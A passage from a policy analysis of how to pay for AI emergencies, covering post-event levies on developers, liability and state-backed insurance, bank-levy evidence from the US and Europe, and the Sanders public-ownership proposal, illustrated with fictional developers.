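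A long loan from the Treasury would help much more with a medium-sized bill than with a huge one. Spreading $16.7 billion over 30 years would lower the levy rate to about 1 percent of revenue. To repay $500 billion over the same period, developers would have to pay $28.9 billion a year, or about $867 billion in total. Their revenue would have to grow to about $600 billion a year before the rate fell to the 4.8 percent in the example.

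The United States did something similar to help pay for the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Between 1987 and 1989, a public corporation sold about $8.2 billion of 30-year bonds, and levies on savings institutions covered the interest. Congress extended the levies to ordinary banks from 1997, and they ended only in 2019. Many institutions that paid in the last years had nothing to do with the crisis. This problem would be even greater in AI, where a company founded in 2045 might still be paying for an attack in 2030. The Treasury would also bear the loss if the industry shrank.

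A more realistic approach is to use the levy for the first part of the cost and have the government pay the rest. Congress could limit the levy to 5 percent of revenue a year. With annual revenue of $100 billion, this would raise $10 billion in two years. That would cover the whole cyberattack bill, but only 60 percent of a $16.7 billion bill and 2 percent of a $500 billion one.

The limit would also protect Kestrel and Wren if Heron failed. Instead of paying 11.4 percent for two years, they would pay 5 percent for about four and a half years, plus any interest. Because a percentage limit rises with the industry's revenue, Congress would not have to keep updating it as it would a limit in dollars.

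The main drawback is that developers would know taxpayers would cover the worst disasters. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear power, points out that a cap on what a company owes does not limit the harm it can cause. Congress could reduce this problem by charging developers in advance for this coverage and requiring safety measures in return. It should also let the developer at fault be sued for costs above the limit, since the limit is meant to protect its competitors.

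### Published proposals

No published proposal appears to set a rate for charging developers after an AI emergency. ARI's plan, for example, would let officials halt or recall a dangerous model, but includes no levy to pay for the response. Proposals that include a charge are mostly meant to help workers who lose their jobs to AI.

| Proposal | Charge | Main use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | The higher of 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | Public jobs |
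| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 3% of revenue from model use | Redistribution to the public |
| Salinas bill | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour used by data centers | Housing, public lands, waste cleanup and infrastructure |
| Senator Bernie Sanders' bill | 50% of a company's shares | A public wealth fund |
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | No amount given | Help for workers |

A 3 percent charge on $100 billion of annual revenue would raise about $3 billion a year. If Congress saved all of it, an emergency fund would reach $10 billion in a little over three years but would need more than 160 years to reach $500 billion. The job bill's rates rise automatically with unemployment, so Congress would not have to vote again in a crisis. An emergency levy could copy this design by staying at zero or a low rate until an official declared an emergency.

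Only the Sanders plan comes close in size to the largest bill. It would take half the equity of certain AI companies, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The price range Anthropic expected for its share sale in November valued the company at between $916 billion and $1.02 trillion, so half would have been worth roughly $500 billion. A company with little cash could also pay more easily in shares. But the shares would probably lose much of their value in an AI emergency, and the government could not sell so many quickly without pushing the price down further. The government would also own half of a company that it might need to shut down.

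Proposals that directly address AI disasters mostly use insurance or compensation funds. The 2019 fund proposal would collect money in advance from AI companies in each sector, such as transport or health care, and nothing from taxpayers or users. Each company's contribution would depend partly on how much victims could expect to win in court. This method works better for self-driving cars, which have frequent and fairly similar accidents, than for a rare attack on many sectors at once.

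In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes making frontier developers liable up to a limit, without proof of fault, and requiring them to insure against the cost. The liability would cover events that cause a catastrophe or "easily could have caused" one. A levy could use the same wording.

In 2026 Trout and colleagues proposed several layers of cover. Frontier developers would set up a jointly owned nonprofit insurer, called a mutual, and could sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. The government would pay for losses above a certain level. A further rule could spread a bankrupt developer's remaining liability over the rest of the industry, much as the levy does when Heron fails. The plan uses the Price-Anderson nuclear scheme as a model but gives no dollar amounts for the AI layers.

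*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that insurers could reliably cover what smaller developers cannot pay, but would add little for the largest, which already control enormous assets. A law could therefore require Wren, the smaller developer, to buy insurance, but for Heron it could rely more on the company's own money.

Ordinary liability insurance would still not cover all of the $10 billion, because it pays only what a developer legally owes, and that usually excludes the cost of public emergency services. Unless Congress made developers liable for these costs, the mutual would not have to pay for the government's $2 billion emergency response.

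## Who bears the cost in the end

A developer that pays a levy might pass the cost on by raising its prices or holding down its staff's pay. If it can deduct the levy from its taxable profits, the Treasury also bears part of the cost because it collects less tax. The developer's owners bear whatever cost remains.

### How the cost moves

Suppose developers sell 10 million AI subscriptions at $100 a month, and the government charges them $6 a month for each one. For every dollar the price rises, 100,000 customers cancel. For every dollar that developers' revenue per subscription falls after the charge, they offer 200,000 fewer subscriptions, because some of their computing no longer covers its cost.

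The price settles at $104, of which developers keep $98. At that price, 400,000 customers cancel, and developers want to sell 400,000 fewer subscriptions. Developers send the government $57.6 million a month, but customers bear two-thirds of that through the higher price. The developers' third may fall on their staff and suppliers as well as their owners.

If customers could switch more easily, so that 400,000 left for every dollar of increase, the price would rise by only $2 and developers would bear two-thirds of the levy. In general, the side that finds it harder to leave the market bears more of it.

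A fixed bill for a past event is much harder to pass on. Suppose Birch Bank, the fictional bank that owed $268.8 million in 2023, makes the most profit by charging 6 percent on business loans. At 6.5 percent it would lose too many borrowers. The special assessment depends on its deposits in December 2022, so it owes the same amount whatever it charges now. Its best rate is therefore still 6 percent, and its owners bear the cost.

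This reasoning has two limits. A bank short of capital might lend less after paying, which would push up interest rates. Banks might also expect the government to impose another assessment. The 2023 assessment came to about 27 basis points of the deposits it covered. A bank that expects one like it every 20 years faces an average cost of 1.35 basis points a year on large deposits, and could pay those depositors slightly less interest to compensate.

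### The Treasury's share

In March 2023, officials promised that taxpayers would bear none of the losses from rescuing depositors. But the special assessment reduced the tax that banks owed.

Since 2018, American banks with more than $50 billion in assets have been unable to deduct their regular deposit insurance premiums from their taxable profits. Banks with $10 billion to $50 billion can deduct only part of them. The FDIC explained in the Federal Register that it imposed the 2023 assessment under the section of the law on systemic risk. These limits do not cover that assessment, so even the largest banks could deduct it.

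At the federal tax rate of 21 percent, a $16.7 billion deduction reduces tax by about $3.5 billion, so banks bear $13.2 billion. Birch would save about $56 million. The public therefore bore about a fifth of the cost, though through a normal business deduction and not a special favor to banks. If Congress had treated the assessment like a regular premium, banks would have borne nearly all of the $3.5 billion as well.

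Some governments let banks deduct their levies and others do not, according to International Tax Review's *Bank levies*. If Congress wanted AI developers to bear the full $10 billion cost of the cyberattack in the earlier example, it could forbid the deduction, or allow it and charge them about $12.7 billion. A developer that was losing money would get no immediate benefit from a deduction, but could usually carry the loss forward and pay less tax later.

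### What happened in Europe

Between 2009 and 2012, 14 European Union countries introduced levies on banks. Economists have studied who bore the cost, usually by comparing banks that paid a lot with banks that paid little or nothing, before and after the levy began.

Hungary's levy was the heaviest, charging large banks 0.53 percent of their assets a year and small banks 0.15 percent from 2010. *Incidence of Bank Levy and Bank Market Power* (Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk, 2013) used the central bank's monthly records on 33 commercial banks from March 2008 to September 2012. It found that the margin large banks earned from interest and fees rose by 0.84 percentage points a year compared with small banks.

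This increase is more than twice the difference between the two levy rates, so the levy probably does not explain all of it. When the economists added cooperative banks, bringing the sample to 185, the estimated increase fell to about 0.24 points. Customers probably bore much of the levy, but the estimates are too far apart to say how much.

The study found that large banks passed costs on to existing mortgage borrowers, raising rates by 1.08 percentage points on loans in Hungarian forints and 0.57 points on loans in foreign currencies. They did not significantly raise rates on new household loans or small business loans. Hungarian banks could change the rate on an existing household loan without the borrower's consent, and charges for early repayment were high, while new borrowers could go to another bank.

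Germany's levy was much smaller. It charged banks between 0.02 and 0.06 percent of their liabilities, excluding equity, customer deposits and the first €300 million. About 77 percent of banks therefore owed nothing. *Taxing banks* (Buch, Hilberg and Tonzer, 2014) compared banks above and below the threshold, using data on up to 162 banks from 2008 to 2011. Total lending by the banks above it was about 6 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Their interest rates on new loans did not change significantly, but they paid companies 0.53 percentage points more on new deposits.

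The higher deposit rates, which benefited some customers, make sense because banks did not owe the levy on deposits. The fall in lending looks too large for such a small charge. The exempt banks were generally smaller, and the study covers only one year after the levy began, so other pressures on large banks may explain part of the fall.

*On the Incidence of Bank Levies* (Kogler, 2019), a broader study of 23 EU countries from 2007 to 2013, found that levies raised lending rates, deposit rates and the margin between them. Banks passed on more of the cost where a few banks dominated the market, and less if they had plenty of capital.

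Poland has taxed large banks' assets at 0.44 percent a year since 2016. *The dark side of bank taxes* (Borsuk, Kowalewski and Qi, 2023) found that banks responded by lending less and charging more. They also shifted household lending from mortgages to riskier, higher-margin consumer loans. *The macroeconomic costs of the bank tax* (Borsuk, Przeworska and colleagues, 2024) followed the effect through to the banks' business borrowers and found that the tax reduced investment and output.

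These studies mostly concern levies that banks expected to pay every year, so they are weak evidence about a one-off charge. Owners bear a fixed charge only if companies believe it is fixed, and the Hungarian case shows how easily companies can come to see a temporary charge as a recurring one. The government called the tax temporary and based it on banks' 2009 assets, but banks soon expected it to become permanent and to follow their current assets.

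### Who would pay for an AI levy?

A levy based on developers' revenue in the quarter before an emergency would work like the 2023 assessment. Raising prices or losing customers afterwards would not change what a developer owed, so its owners would bear most of the cost.

A continuing tax on AI revenue would be easier to pass on to customers. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a policy institute, told Bloomberg Government that consumers would ultimately pay a new tax on AI. A spokesperson for Tom Steyer's campaign said the token tax Steyer has proposed would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers." But a company that pays more for AI because of the tax can still raise its own prices.

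The table divides the $10 billion bill for the cyberattack. For the continuing tax, it assumes that developers pass on two-thirds of the cost, as in the subscription example. It also assumes that developers are profitable and can deduct the levy, and it ignores lost sales.

| Type of levy | Customers | Owners | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge on past revenue | Nothing | $7.9 billion | $2.1 billion |
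| Continuing tax, if all customers are profitable companies | $5.3 billion | $2.6 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Continuing tax, if all customers are households | $6.7 billion | $2.6 billion | $0.7 billion |

The Treasury's share stays the same when customers are companies, because they can deduct the higher price of AI. Households cannot.

It is uncertain how much of the levy developers could pass on to customers. The market is concentrated, which made it easier for banks to raise prices in their industry, and a company that has built its software around one model may find it hard to switch. But many customers can switch models quickly, and some could use open-weight models whose developers pay no levy.

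Two ways of making a levy more affordable would also make it easier to pass on to customers. Spreading the bill over 30 years would turn it into a permanent cost of selling AI. Limiting each year's bill to 5 percent of current revenue would have a similar effect on any developer that reached the limit, because each extra $100 of sales would add $5 to that year's bill. Congress could base the limit on past revenue instead, but this would give little protection to a developer whose sales collapsed after the emergency.

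### What a levy does to caution

A levy shared after an emergency makes careful developers pay for careless ones. It also weakens each developer's reason to spend money on safety.

Suppose a safety measure would reduce the chance of the $10 billion emergency by one percentage point, saving $100 million on average. If the three fictional developers split the cost of the emergency in proportion to revenue, the measure saves Heron about $57 million, Kestrel $38 million and Wren $4 million. If the measure costs $30 million, Heron and Kestrel each have reason to pay for it alone, but Wren does not. If it costs $60 million, none of them does, although it would still save more than it costs.

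The incentive is still much stronger than in banking, where Birch's share of a similar saving would be only $1.6 million. But the incentive disappears if a developer expects to go bankrupt before it has to pay. *Bank levy and bank risk‐taking*, a related theoretical study, finds that a levy on banks' secured debt can discourage them from choosing a gamble over a prudent investment only if they owe the levy regardless of how they perform.

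Charging riskier companies more in advance should work better, but companies respond to whatever the government measures. *Can taxes tame the banks?* (Devereux, Johannesen and Vella, 2015) studied more than 2,700 EU banks from 2004 to 2012, comparing those that had to pay a levy on borrowing with similar-sized banks that did not. The levies raised the average bank's equity by about 1.3 percentage points of its assets, so it had more of its owners' money to absorb losses.

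But the banks also bought riskier assets. The average risk weight, which regulators use to decide how much capital an asset requires, rose by about 4 points. This canceled roughly half of the improvement, and all of it when the economists compared banks only with others in the same region of Europe. The levies had little or no effect on the overall risk of the banks that were initially least safe.

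If a levy were based on training compute, an AI developer could pay less by training a smaller model. It could then give that model more freedom to act on customers' computers, so the danger might not fall.

### Would developers watch one another?

Companies that share the cost of an emergency have a reason to stop their competitors from causing one. The best evidence that they can do so comes from nuclear power. Reactor owners that belong to the industry's mutual insurer must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body that inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout describes a case in which a company ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took its warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

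The institute could do this because it had inspectors inside the plants. A shared bill would give Kestrel a reason to worry about Heron's models, but no right to examine them. Nuclear operators also have fewer secrets to protect from one another than AI developers, which compete for the same customers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that developers might break antitrust law by sharing safety information directly, and suggests using the government or a private oversight body as an intermediary. A levy would therefore produce little mutual supervision without an independent inspector.

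A levy might also discourage developers from reporting incidents. Suppose Heron discovers that criminals have stolen one of its models. It warns the government, which spends $500 million to prevent an attack. Heron would owe about $287 million of that, and its competitors the rest. An executive who thought an attack was unlikely might decide not to report the theft.

New York's law already requires large developers to report serious incidents, but officials cannot easily punish a developer for failing to report an incident they never hear about. Congress could encourage reporting by lowering a developer's share of the bill if it gave a prompt warning and raising it if the developer hid the danger. American aviation regulators similarly waive certain penalties for pilots who quickly report their own unintentional violations. The discount should not apply to damages for carelessness, or a developer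 could avoid paying for its mistakes by reporting them.

### Making the developer at fault pay

A levy is only one way to make developers pay. The alternatives reach different parts of the cost.

| Method | The government's emergency costs | Private losses | Does it reward caution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy after an emergency | Yes, up to any limit | Only compensation the government pays | Weakly |
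| Legal liability | Usually not, unless Congress changes the law | Yes, until the developer runs out of money | Yes, unless the loss would bankrupt the developer anyway |
| Compulsory insurance backed by the state | Only if developers are liable for them | Yes, with the state covering the largest losses | Yes, if prices follow risk |
| General AI tax | If Congress provides the money | If Congress provides the money | Hardly at all |
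| Public ownership | If Congress provides the money | If Congress provides the money | Possibly, through the government's votes as a shareholder |

Legal liability gives developers the strongest reason to be careful because the developer at fault pays. In the cyberattack example, it could also cover the $36.5 billion of private losses that the levy leaves out. But a developer cannot pay more than it has. If it is worth $100 billion and its model could cause $1 trillion of damage, the $900 billion it could not pay gives it no financial reason to be more careful.

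To deal with this, Trout proposes making insurance compulsory and capping liability well above what developers could pay themselves. With a limit of $200 billion, victims could collect twice what this developer is worth. Trout thinks a much higher limit would only make developers do less, without making them more careful.

Insurance also corrects a bias toward optimism. The developers that grow fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay now for a distant and uncertain loss.

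The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed another way to deal with damage too large for anyone to pay. When a model causes a smaller harm that suggests a much larger danger, courts would add punitive damages for the disaster that could have happened. This would charge developers while they were still solvent. But judges and juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened, and Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects their estimates to vary widely. He also thinks the damages might violate the constitutional right to due process.

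Other proposals would reduce developers' liability. Under Ball's, developers that volunteer for inspection by government-authorized private bodies would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If Heron had this protection and a customer used its model for the cyberattack, victims might be unable to recover anything from Heron.

If a law protected developers from lawsuits, a levy would be more useful, because it does not depend on winning a lawsuit. But the levy would mainly cover the government's costs, so victims would still bear most private losses.

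### Insurance with the state behind it

Private insurers can cover a risk only if they can estimate it and limit their possible losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists both conditions among the standard tests of insurability, along with randomness and an affordable premium. An AI catastrophe could fail several of these tests, so some proposals make the government the insurer of last resort.

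Trout would require every developer above a certain level of training compute to buy cover from the government. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, based on its estimated risk. He criticizes the fees that nuclear operators once paid for government cover. Those fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower its fee by running its plant more safely.

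The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including people who work for the developers. It would reward honest answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays more for answers that are more common than the participants predicted. For example, if 30 percent of experts say that a model has at least a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, but the group predicted that only 15 percent would say so, that answer earns a bonus. If most of the others answer honestly, each expert can expect the highest reward for giving their real opinion.

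Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout proposes ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee and surveying mostly independent experts. This might work for familiar dangers, but honest experts can still be wrong about an unprecedented event. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

Trout wants some of the fees to pay for safety research, with the government adding more money to projects that several developers support. A project's total funding would be calculated by adding the square roots of the developers' contributions and squaring the result. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing.

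Using a fee on training runs to fund research would encourage companies to work together on problems they share, but money spent on research is not available for an emergency. Taxpayers would have to cover the loss unless the government saved part of the fees or imposed a levy afterwards. Because developers would pay the fee on every new training run, they could probably pass on more of it than they could of a fixed bill.

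The layered insurance plan from Trout and colleagues also leaves the largest losses to the government. They argue that promising in advance to cover these losses lets the government demand something in return, such as security measures and premiums. They note that the government has made a modest profit from the similar nuclear system.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects that state-backed schemes for AI leave the public to bear the losses while companies keep the profits, the same objection IMF staff raised to bank rescues. It finds little academic support for schemes that rely entirely on the state, except where the government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

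Trout replies that the government is already an unpaid insurer, because it cannot credibly promise to abandon victims or let a vital industry collapse. This is a good argument for charging a premium but a weaker one for covering developers' own losses, since the government could compensate the public without compensating developers.

### General taxes and public ownership

A general AI tax can raise money before anyone knows what the emergency will be. It does not require finding the developer at fault, and Congress could use the revenue for costs that neither lawsuits nor insurance covers. But under a 3 percent tax on all AI revenue, careful and careless developers would pay the same rate. Because the tax is continuing, customers would probably bear much of it.

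Public ownership would leave more of the cost with the owners. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders' 2026 bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require each company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI to give the Treasury enough new shares to own half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, and an existing owner's 10 percent stake would fall to 5 percent. Raising prices would not undo this, because the Treasury would own half of the extra profit too.

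However, the bill would also tax every later issue of shares. To sell 10 million shares to investors, the company would have to give the Treasury another 10 million. Raising money for new computing would become more expensive, and the company could pass some of that cost on to customers. The same rule covers shares given to employees, so staff might bear part of the cost through smaller awards.

The bill would make up to 5 percent of the fund's average value available each year, minus running costs. If the fund were worth $500 billion, that would be about $25 billion, more than enough to cover the cost of the cyberattack. But the money is meant for payments to the public and for needs such as health care and housing, so Congress would have to decide how much could go to an emergency response. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue an insolvent AI company.

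It might also encourage caution. A public commission would vote the Treasury's shares and place directors on each company's board, with instructions to promote public safety even when that reduced profit. Those directors could delay the release of a dangerous model, which a levy cannot do.

But public ownership would make a levy much less effective at protecting taxpayers. If the Treasury owned half of every developer and then imposed the $10 billion charge, it would lose $2.1 billion in tax and half of the remaining $7.9 billion as a shareholder. The public would bear just over $6 billion of the charge.
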